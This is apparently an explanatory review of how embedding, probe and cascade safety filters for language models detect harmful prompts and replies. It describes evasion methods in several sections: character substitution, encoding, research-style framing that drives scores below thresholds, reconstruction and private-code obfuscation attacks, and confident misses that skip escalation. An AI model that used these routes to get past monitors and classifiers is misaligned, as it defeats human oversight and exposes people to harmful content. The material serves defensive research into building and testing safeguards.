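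Scoring each prompt by its highest single-token scores caught every long attack, but it also raised false alarms, because a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens nearly always contains a few that score high by chance. Averaging the scores over ten tokens before taking the highest removed most of these false alarms. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

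Short windows work less well when the harm is spread across a text. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests on high-stakes conversations, probes that used the highest score from any token or window did worse overall than probes that used every token, though they came close on one dataset. A filter could use both kinds of score, but each extra score adds another chance of a false alarm.

### Harm that depends on the rest of the conversation

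A conversation can gradually become harmful even if no single message is clearly harmful. A user might ask which household chemicals are dangerous, then which ones react together, and then how much of each to use. A filter that scores each message separately can't detect how the questions fit together.

Li and colleagues tested HoloAegis on 496 conversations, some of which contained attacks spread over several turns. Its best AUC was 0.66 when it used only the last turn. They then kept two running averages of the conversation's embeddings, one that changed quickly with each new turn and one that changed slowly. A large difference between the two suggests that the subject has shifted. With this information, the AUC rose to 0.73.

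The improvement is plausible but uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals (0.56 to 0.74 and 0.65 to 0.81) overlap considerably. More history wasn't enough by itself, since using the last three turns gave an AUC of only 0.64. A change of subject is also an imperfect sign of harm, because people change the subject for many reasons.

The Gemini probes had similar trouble with synthetic conversations that moved from harmless questions about cybersecurity to malicious ones. The averaging probe missed 63% of these, compared with 14% of short attacks, even though its training data included such conversations. The probe that used ten-token windows missed 26%. Another design missed only 3%, but it flagged 70% of the harmless conversations about security. The malicious conversations imitated deliberate attackers, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for people who drift into a harmful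 subject without planning to.

#### Replies that need their prompt

A filter that embeds only the reply can't detect harm that depends on the prompt. Embedding the prompt and reply together adds that context, but the embedding may still not represent how the two relate.

No recent study seems to measure how much recall an embedding-based filter loses for this reason. The closest evidence comes from a different task, deciding whether an answer agrees with a source passage. Ronchetti tested this on HaluBench, a collection of passages, questions and answers. Comparing embeddings gave AUCs between 0.46 and 0.56, about the same as guessing. A correct answer and a wrong one about the same passage share nearly all of their words and subject matter, so their embeddings are probably very similar. Truncation wasn't the main reason for the low scores, because the encoder did no better on short examples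 that it could process in full.

Li and colleagues report a much better AUC of 0.83 for HoloAegis on HaluBench. They had a larger set of labelled examples, but the way they divided the data may matter more. HaluBench combines six sources, and several questions often share a passage. Ronchetti kept every passage and question in the bank out of the test. Li and colleagues don't describe a similar check, so HoloAegis may have matched familiar passages or sources instead of evaluating the answers.

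### Other languages

A filter trained mostly on English may miss harm in other languages, but recent results don't show how large the problem is. One of Fomin's datasets consists of jailbreaks in several languages. When Fomin withheld it from training, the Llama probe caught 56% of them. The probe correctly classified 79% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a mostly malicious English collection. The attacks differ in style as well as language, so the gap can't be attributed to language alone.

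HoloAegis detected Chinese fraud well, with an AUC of 0.975 on 10,000 texts from a fraud collection, although its encoder had been trained on English. The encoder evidently separated fraudulent from ordinary Chinese texts. But Li and colleagues built the anchors from labelled Chinese examples, so the result doesn't show that a filter with only English examples would work. Fraud is also a narrow category, and their tests suggest that narrow categories are easier to detect.

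This result is still encouraging for developers with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples in the new language, because they may be able to keep the existing encoder and replace only the anchors. A direct test of the language gap would be to translate the same harmful and harmless replies into several languages and compare recall at a fixed threshold. There seems to be no such test from 2025 or 2026 for an embedding-based filter on replies.

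## How well do they hold up against deliberate evasion?

Embedding-based filters catch almost all of some kinds of disguised text and miss others completely, depending on how far the disguise moves the embedding. Most of the evidence for this comes from fixed tests, in which researchers alter a set of harmful texts once and count how many the filter still catches. In an adaptive test, the tester uses the filter's response to each attempt to choose the next one, as a determined evader would.

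A good result on a fixed test can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a filter catches 95% of altered texts, and each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is then 92%:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

Real evasion attempts aren't independent. Some requests may never get through, but a tester who learns from each result should do better than one who guesses each time.

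### Fixed tests of embedding-based filters

Li and colleagues tested HoloAegis on prompts in which similar-looking characters replaced some letters. The AUC fell from 0.958 to 0.881, so the filter wrongly ranked about 1 in 8 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, up from 1 in 24. They ran the test once, with one random set of substitutions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The score of a version that compared prompts with all the stored training texts, instead of the anchors, fell by about the same amount, from 0.955 to 0.884. This suggests that the damage happens in the encoder, before the comparison. An encoder splits text into tokens it learned in training. A misspelled word often breaks into several uncommon tokens, whose vectors carry less of the word's meaning.

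Ahmed and colleagues tried three other changes on Reflex-Guard, using the classifier head with the best recall and its default threshold of 0.25. They scored only prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Prompts | Average harm score | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless characters added | 60 | 0.79 | 100% |
| Encoded, with a decoding step before the filter | 100 | 0.63 | 100% |
| Encoded, without the decoding step | 100 | 0.09 | 7% |
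| Harmless-looking framing | 60 | 0.05 | 0% |

Adding meaningless characters had little effect because the harmful request was still there in plain words and dominated the embedding. But this kind of noise comes from attacks on text generators, so the result doesn't show what would happen if someone chose the characters to lower the filter's score. The result for encoded prompts is also limited, because the decoding step recognises only one encoding.

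The framed prompts present a harmful request as part of a legitimate activity, such as research or teaching, which moves the embedding towards harmless text. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 of them, while 0.04 caught 75% and 0.07 caught none. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the lower threshold whenever a prompt contains typical framing phrases. However, they found that threshold using the same 60 prompts, and an evader could avoid those phrases. The paper also reports that most of the framed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, and a threshold of 0.03 would miss those.

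### Word statistics and learned representations

A filter doesn't have to use embeddings. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that count words and short runs of characters, giving more weight to those that are rare across the whole set of texts. Using 43,523 prompts from nine public collections, they compared these classifiers with two fine-tuned models: the encoder DeBERTa-v3 and Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters.

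The table gives F1 scores for three tests. In the first, the training and test prompts came from the same collections. In the second, the obfuscation test, the prompts contained altered spelling, typing errors and invisible characters. In the third, the researchers trained the classifiers on four collections and tested them on the other five.

| Classifier | Same sources | Obfuscated | Unseen sources |
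|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees), word and character counts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Linear classifier, character counts | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Linear classifier, word counts | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

LightGBM beat Gemma by 26 points on obfuscated prompts, but on prompts from unseen sources it caught only 26% of the malicious ones, while Gemma caught 67%. The F1 scores in the last column can be misleading because 97% of those test prompts were malicious, so a filter that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.985.

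The two kinds of classifier plausibly fail in different places because one relies on spelling and the other on learned representations of words. The word "chocolate" contains seven three-letter sequences, and a typo in the seventh letter changes only three of them, so a classifier that counts these sequences can still use the other four. But "doctor" and "physician" share no three-letter sequences, so training that classifier on one word doesn't help it recognize the other. A learned representation places the two words close together because they occur in similar contexts, but a misspelling can disrupt the tokens it depends on.

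The paper's other results suggest that training data explains much of LightGBM's lead. In an appendix, LightGBM scores an F1 of only 0.35 on the same obfuscated prompts, apparently for a version trained on clean text. The version that scored 0.95 was probably trained on obfuscated examples. The linear classifier with word counts also scored 0.91, which it could do only if its training data included the altered spellings, because it treats each one as a new word.

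Another model in the study, Mamba-130M, scored 0.93 on obfuscated prompts, and its training data did include such text. The comparison is therefore better evidence for training a filter on disguised examples than for replacing embeddings with character counts. Such training, however, prepares a filter only for disguises the developer thought of.

The unseen-source test isn't strictly a test of evasion, because two of the five withheld collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of ordinary harmful requests that nobody had rewritten to get past these classifiers. The failure is still relevant to evasion, since rewording a request can also take it outside the vocabulary of the training data.

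#### Confident misses

Majhi and colleagues used LightGBM as the first classifier in a system called GuardChain, which allows prompts that score below 0.35, blocks those above 0.65 and sends the rest to a larger model. Many of LightGBM's misses on unseen sources had low harm scores, which makes them harder to correct.

Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.45 and 0.05. LightGBM alone, with a threshold of 0.5, would miss both. In GuardChain, the prompt at 0.45 goes to the larger model, which may catch it. Lowering the threshold a little could also catch it. The prompt at 0.05 gets no second check, and a threshold low enough to catch it would probably flag many harmless prompts.

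Counts reported by Majhi and colleagues imply that LightGBM confidently passed at most 60% of the malicious prompts from unseen sources (1,910 of 3,196). They give the figure as 72% (2,307), but that includes 397 prompts that the larger model caught, and LightGBM sent prompts to the larger model only when it was uncertain about them.

They attribute these misses to unfamiliar vocabulary. A word that never appeared in training has almost no weight, so the ordinary words around it determine the score and the prompt is rated harmless rather than uncertain. An embedding-based filter can also be confidently wrong. The framed prompts that Reflex-Guard missed scored 0.05 on average, far below its threshold of 0.25.

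#### Guard models on new attacks

A larger model isn't necessarily a reliable second check. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, correctly judged 91.0% of the prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data.

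One attack also made two of the guard models write harmful content instead of blocking it. A classifier head can't fail this way because it only outputs a score.

### Adaptive tests

In January 2025, Anthropic published the results of a large adaptive test of its first Constitutional Classifiers. These classifiers were fine-tuned versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not embedding-based filters, but the test shows how much effort serious adaptive testing takes.

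According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would work on nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 actively took part over two months. Anthropic gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, described the system's design, and offered rewards of up to $15,000. For most of the programme, it also told them which of their answers had succeeded and let them try again.

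The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, an estimate based partly on their own reports. None of their 113 submissions got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, and none matched that model's full detail on more than five. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was far too strict to use.

Anthropic then built a more practical version, using the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. It increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test, the guarded model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The small increase in refusals was measured on this version, while the 3,000 hours of human testing were on the earlier one.

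In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used the same method to guard against questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who passed at least one of its eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service, because participants could see from an automatic grader when an answer was harmful enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

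A small encoder would probably do worse against the same attacks. Anthropic compared classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones were consistently more robust, although all five were language models. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the later Constitutional Classifiers++ as more robust than the first system. Adaptive tests have also defeated many other published defences, including twelve in one study that Fomin cites.

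Some developers now test their own filters against adaptive attacks, which respond to the filter's feedback. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a filter that uses a language model's token scores to detect jailbreaks, and reports stable results against such attacks. In the same tests, 93% of the prompts from one adaptive attack got past PromptGuard, Meta's small fine-tuned encoder. An independent test of SelfGrader would be more convincing, because the filter's developers have less reason than an outsider to keep looking for weaknesses.

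Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report an adaptive test. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could work out where HoloAegis's anchors lie, and they leave changing the anchors periodically to future work. They have published the anchors, so anyone can test texts against this version in private. A developer would be safer using anchors made from unpublished examples, but it isn't clear how much safer.

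### What evasion costs the evader

Getting a reply past a filter is useful only if the reply is correct and the evader can read it. A filter on the prompt checks text that the evader wrote and can revise freely. With a filter on the reply, the generator has to write the disguised text itself, and the effort may make its answer worse. Researchers measure this loss as a share of the model's normal accuracy:

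cost = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and an attack lowers this to 60%, the cost is 25%.

It takes an expert to judge whether instructions for a weapon would work. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by making models refuse harmless questions about mathematics and biology, then using eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers. Some jailbreaks reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 92%, while others had almost no effect. Those that substantially reworded the question reduced accuracy the most.

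More capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 attacks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice science questions. Most of the attacks disguised both the prompt and the reply. Performance fell by an average of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, partly because weaker models often failed to decode the disguised question.

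The penalty also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that required the least.

Attacks that were better at evading the classifiers didn't necessarily reduce the model's accuracy more. The attack that was best at getting past Anthropic's deployed classifiers lowered Opus 4.6's accuracy by just 2%. Different versions of that attack also lowered accuracy by about the same amount, regardless of how low the classifier scored them. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on this loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe to release.

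That advice is sensible, although multiple-choice questions may understate how much the attacks degrade answers for someone who needs long, detailed instructions. A long answer has more room for errors, and an evader without expert knowledge may not notice them. In an early experiment on a task with many steps, some of the attacks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result for each attack, whereas a real evader wouldn't know in advance which way was best.

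Finding an attack that works also takes the evader time. In Anthropic's public demonstration, participants put in thousands of hours of combined effort to produce one universal jailbreak. Once someone shares such an attack, other people can use it without repeating the search. Anthropic says that in normal service it could update the classifiers when it finds a weakness and investigate users who repeatedly trigger them.

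## How do they work in combination with larger models?

In a cascade, a small filter checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a larger model, which makes the final decision. This saves computation because the larger model processes only part of the traffic. The small filter can flag some harmless exchanges, since the larger model can clear them, but it has to catch most of the harmful ones because any it misses never reach the larger model.

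### Escalating instead of refusing

In a cascade, a small filter sends the text it flags to a larger model, so a false alarm leads to an extra check rather than a refusal. The developer can therefore set a low threshold and accept many false alarms to get high recall. In OpenAI's biology safeguards for GPT-5, for example, the first classifier only decides whether text is related to biology, according to the model's system card as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. Embeddings suit this kind of task because they capture topic better than intent.

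Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, calculate the average cost of a check as follows:

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

C₁ is the cost per check of the small filter, C₂ is the cost per check of the larger model, and f is the share of harmless texts that the small filter escalates. The formula leaves out harmful texts because they are too rare to affect the average. The table applies it to the invented filter from the first section, assuming the filter costs 1 unit per check and a guard model costs 100.

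| Threshold | Harmful exchanges escalated | Harmless exchanges escalated | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% | 20% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 6 |
| 0.8 | 50% | 1% | 2 |
| no small filter | 100% | 100% | 100 |

A threshold of 0.2 would be unusable for blocking because it flags a fifth of harmless exchanges. In the cascade, it cuts compute by almost 80% and still passes 95% of harmful exchanges to the guard model. The higher thresholds save slightly more compute but miss far more harmful exchanges.

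The guard model never receives the harmful exchanges that the small filter lets through, so the cascade can't catch more than either model would alone. Suppose that alone, the small filter catches 95% of harmful exchanges and the guard model catches 90%. The cascade catches 90% if the guard model also misses everything the filter misses, but only 85% if the two models miss entirely different exchanges.

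Combining the models reduces false alarms, because the system blocks an exchange only if both models flag it. If the guard model alone wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges and the two models' errors are independent, the cascade wrongly flags 0.2%. Two models with different weaknesses therefore produce fewer false alarms but also miss more harm.

The lost recall matters most when someone is trying to evade the system. According to the 2025 study, if an attacker can get the weak model to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence, the prompt will never reach the stronger model.

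#### When a cascade saves nothing

A cascade reduces average compute or delay only if C₁ is less than (1 − f) × C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the compute or delay per input of the first and second stages, and f is the fraction of inputs escalated. Chen's prompt filter, COGNIT-Guard, did not meet this condition for delay in a live test on 130 prompts. Its first stage, a classifier based on word frequencies, checks every prompt and escalates the ones it is unsure about to an encoder with 322 million parameters. The classifier took 39 ms per prompt and escalated 5.4% of them. The average delay was 42 ms, compared with 22 ms for the encoder alone. However, the cascade kept about 95% of the prompts off the specialised chip that runs the encoder, which could be worth the extra 20 ms to a busy service.

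In an offline test with the word-frequency features already computed, Chen reports an average time of 14.3 ms with 34% of prompts escalated. That figure matches a calculation that omits the first classifier's time for the escalated prompts. Including that time gives an average of about 17.8 ms. With 61% escalated, the corrected average is 23.8 ms, so the cascade is again slower than the encoder.

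### Using the generator's own work as the first stage

An activation probe needs very little extra compute as a first stage because the generator has already done nearly all of the computing. The 2025 study tested how well such probes detect requests about biological weapons from the prompt alone. The researchers trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful, and compared them with separate language models of four sizes, which used about 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the generator.

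| Detector | Extra computing, as a share of the generator's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | about 0.1% | worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe using the highest moving average of token scores | about 0.1% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | about 3% | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Copy of the generator's final layer, retrained | about 4% | about the same as the 25% classifier |

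Anthropic kept the generator's design confidential, so some of these compute estimates are only illustrative. The performance ranking is based on measured results, mainly at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%. The researchers describe the better probes as comparable to a classifier 2% of the generator's size.

They then put each detector in front of a classifier as large as the generator itself. With the moving-average probe or the retrained layer as the first stage, compute use fell more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. At some settings, the two stages together performed slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers think the first stage removed more of the large classifier's false alarms than of its correct detections.

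About 2,500 of the harmful test prompts came from people trying to break different classifiers on different models, and nobody had tried to evade the probes. Attackers did face a probe in the next system.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

In January 2026, Anthropic published Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues developed it in stages and paid outside red-teamers to attack each version, using eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave.

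| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange filter | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and language model combined | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

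#### Why the exchange filter did better

Two kinds of attack got past the separate filters. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and asks the generator to put them together. The prompt filter does not flag the pieces. In an obfuscation attack, the user tells the generator to write in a private code, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". A filter that reads only the reply processes it as a text about food, but an exchange filter also reads the instruction that explains the code. Reconstruction attacks also tend to become recognisable once the generator starts to reassemble the request.

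The exchange filter had about half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the separate filters, but this difference could be due to chance. At the separate filters' rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about one time in five. The time needed to find an attack also suggests an improvement. Four attacks on the separate filters worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange filter worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

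#### Making the first stage cheaper

The first cascade used two language models. The smaller one needed about a third as much compute as the larger and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the larger model uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the small model accounts for 77% of that. Any further large reduction had to come from the first stage, so the developers replaced the small model with a probe.

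When the generator is Google's Gemma 3 27B, a linear probe that reads every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

#### Training a probe to score unfinished text

The probe has to score a reply while the generator is still writing it, but the training labels describe whole exchanges. If a harmful exchange begins with harmless small talk, ordinary training penalises the probe for giving the small talk a low score. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by weighting the penalty at each token:

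weight of token t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ)

Here z_t is the probe's score at token t, before conversion to a probability, and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. The constant τ, set to 1 in the paper, controls how much more weight high scores get.

Suppose an exchange has three tokens with scores of −2, −2 and 3, which give weights of 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the average penalty falls from 1.43 with equal weights to 0.08, so training no longer pushes the probe to raise its score for the harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the penalty rises from 1.10 to 3.01 because nearly all the weight falls on the high-scoring token. The higher penalty is also desirable because a single confident mistake would cut off a harmless reply.

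In training, the developers averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window. A window of 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones did worse. In use, they replaced the window with a moving average, which needs only one stored number instead of the last 16 scores.

They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with each classifier's threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Weighting and averaging each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The full probe, which read all of the generator's layers, let through about 1.4% of attacks, and versions that read fewer layers let through more. The full probe beat the small language model from the first cascade and almost matched the larger one, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

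#### Combining the two scores

In a simple cascade, the larger model's verdict replaces the small filter's. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses both scores for any exchange that the probe escalates:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × language model score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the language model gives it −1, the final score is 0.65. With a threshold of 0, the system blocks the exchange even though the language model alone would have passed it.

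Averaging helps when the two models make different mistakes. The two language models ranked the red-teaming exchanges more similarly to each other than the probe and the Haiku-based classifier did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than the two language models did together. The developers chose the best weights using the test exchanges, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku-based classifier.

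#### Results in use

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the developers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the combined score flagged 0.05%, or about 1 in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The probe could therefore be wrong about more than 99% of the exchanges it escalated without causing many refusals.

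Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, including correct flags, so the true false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.05%. The summary also reports an 87% drop from the first Constitutional Classifiers, which refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. The drop is smaller in the table, where the developers' own version of that older design refused 0.073%. Both intermediate systems in the table refused less than the final one.

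The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the single exchange filter, and about one twenty-ninth as much as the older pair of filters. The first cascade reduced computation by a factor of 5.4, and the probe reduced it roughly eightfold further. About a threefold reduction in the first step came from a newer classifier and more efficient software, which would have reduced the computation for a single filter too. Anthropic puts the added computation at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

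Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the original pair of filters' rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of one or none. At the first cascade's rate, the expected number was 1.7, so the test can't show that adding the probe made the system harder to break. It does suggest that an eightfold saving came without an obvious loss of security.

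Comparisons between the versions are also rough because the developers changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions. The bounty programme may also understate the risk from the most skilled attackers. No participant fully broke the first cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### When escalation makes the results worse

Constitutional Classifiers++ combines an activation probe with a language model that Anthropic trained to enforce the same rules. A developer who pairs an external encoder with somebody else's guard model may get a different result. Li and colleagues tested such a pair on prompts. Their filter, HoloAegis, classified prompts that scored far from 0.5 and escalated those in a band around 0.5 to the guard model WildGuard. The table gives the AUC for each model alone, for the cascade, and for each model on only the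 escalated prompts.

| Test set | HoloAegis alone | WildGuard alone | Cascade | HoloAegis on escalated prompts | WildGuard on escalated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| HarmBench | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| ToxicChat | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.975 | – | – |

The large improvement on XSTest, the collection of harmless and harmful prompts with similar wording, took almost as much computing as sending everything to WildGuard, because the cascade escalated 96% of the prompts. WildGuard alone would have given a better result. The 4% that HoloAegis decided by itself probably account for much of the difference.

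On HarmBench, the cascade made results worse by escalating HoloAegis's uncertain cases to WildGuard, because HoloAegis ranked even those cases better than WildGuard did. The cascade beat both models only on ToxicChat, where they were equally good.

A score near 0.5 shows that a text is harder for the filter than other texts are, but not how hard it is for the larger model. The filter may still be right more often than the larger model on these texts. A high confidence score is no safer to rely on, since HoloAegis also made confident errors on XSTest. To decide which model should have the final say, the developer has to test both on labelled examples of the same kind of text.

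The drop on HarmBench may also have occurred because the two models' scores aren't comparable. The cascade's AUC of 0.84 is lower than either model's AUC on the escalated prompts, which suggests such a mismatch. Suppose WildGuard separates prompts perfectly, giving harmful ones 0.3 and harmless ones 0.1. If HoloAegis gives a harmless prompt 0.35 and doesn't escalate it, that prompt ranks above every harmful one that WildGuard scored. Li and colleagues note that WildGuard's scores were compressed into a narrow range, so this could easily have happened. Rescaling the scores before combining them might recover part of the loss.

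Li and colleagues recommend choosing the model by subject area instead of by confidence. The developer would compare the two models once in each area and then always use the better one there. This is practical for a company that runs separate chatbots for, say, banking and medicine. It is harder for a general chatbot, which would first have to classify each prompt by subject. Sorting by subject could also send prompts to the wrong model, since XSTest and HarmBench both include requests about violence and crime.

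### Letting the generator review its own conversation

The larger model in a cascade can also be the model that wrote the output. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the case, and gives a one-sentence reason.

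When the generator assesses a conversation itself, it only needs to read the instruction and write a few tokens, because it still has the intermediate results from processing the conversation in memory. A separate guard model would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computing at less than 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

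At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a language model following written instructions, so these figures measure agreement with another model and don't count harm that both overlooked.

The quality of the assessment depends heavily on the generator. In a test of four model sizes that 凤凰网 describes, recall at the same false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. (Either the conversations differed from those behind the 78% figure or the largest model wasn't Fable 5.) A developer with a small generator would do better with a separate filter.

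Self-assessment seems to work well on new kinds of harm. When Anthropic left all fraud examples out of the training data, the model still caught more than 80% of fraud cases. Probes and classifier heads usually do worse on harms missing from their training data.

#### Why it runs in the background

The method is much less effective for blocking. According to 凤凰网, using it to stop replies in real time reduced the success rate of attacks only from 79% to 54%. Attackers can see which request was blocked and try other wordings. Anthropic therefore runs the assessments silently. Each night it groups the flags by customer and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in a day to its safety team.

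Grouping the flags also makes a 1% false-positive rate tolerable, although that is twenty times the flag rate of Constitutional Classifiers++. If errors were independent, a customer with 20 harmless conversations a day would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting three or more flags on a given day. But real errors tend to fall on the same users, such as toxicologists, so a person still has to look at the account.

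When a check runs in the background, the user has already received the reply. This matters less for misuse that takes many conversations than for a single answer that could help someone build a weapon. In one case, Anthropic used self-assessment to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, and reported them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September 2026, self-assessment led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams.

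The blogger O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the same model both writes the reply and judges it. A jailbreak that gets Claude to help may also lead it to judge the conversation harmless, whereas a separate filter, even a much weaker one, isn't exposed to that influence. This is a good reason to keep separate filters, although the results on real misuse show that many harmful conversations don't deceive the reviewer.

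### Checking what each layer contributes

Developers can't measure the recall of a cascade's first stage from the cases it escalates, because the misses are among the cases it passes. They have to recheck a sample of the passed cases, few of which are harmful. If 1,000 of every million exchanges are harmful, and the first stage escalates 95% of those and 20% of the harmless ones, it passes about 799,000 exchanges, of which 50 are harmful. The developer would have to recheck about 16,000 passed exchanges, on average, to find one miss.

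Self-assessment can help here because it covers every conversation, including those a probe has passed. Zhang and colleagues report that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

A test of the whole system can also hide a weak layer. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that every version with full safeguards refused all the requests in a test about evading biological screening. But when OpenAI switched off the separate classifiers, an early version of the model rarely refused the requests, which showed that the classifiers had been responsible for nearly all of the refusals. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request without the classifiers.

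Mistakes in the surrounding software can disable a filter completely. Cunningham and colleagues found during red-teaming that these bugs can be as effective as a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a larger failure, in which a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the record of flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the affected period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams.
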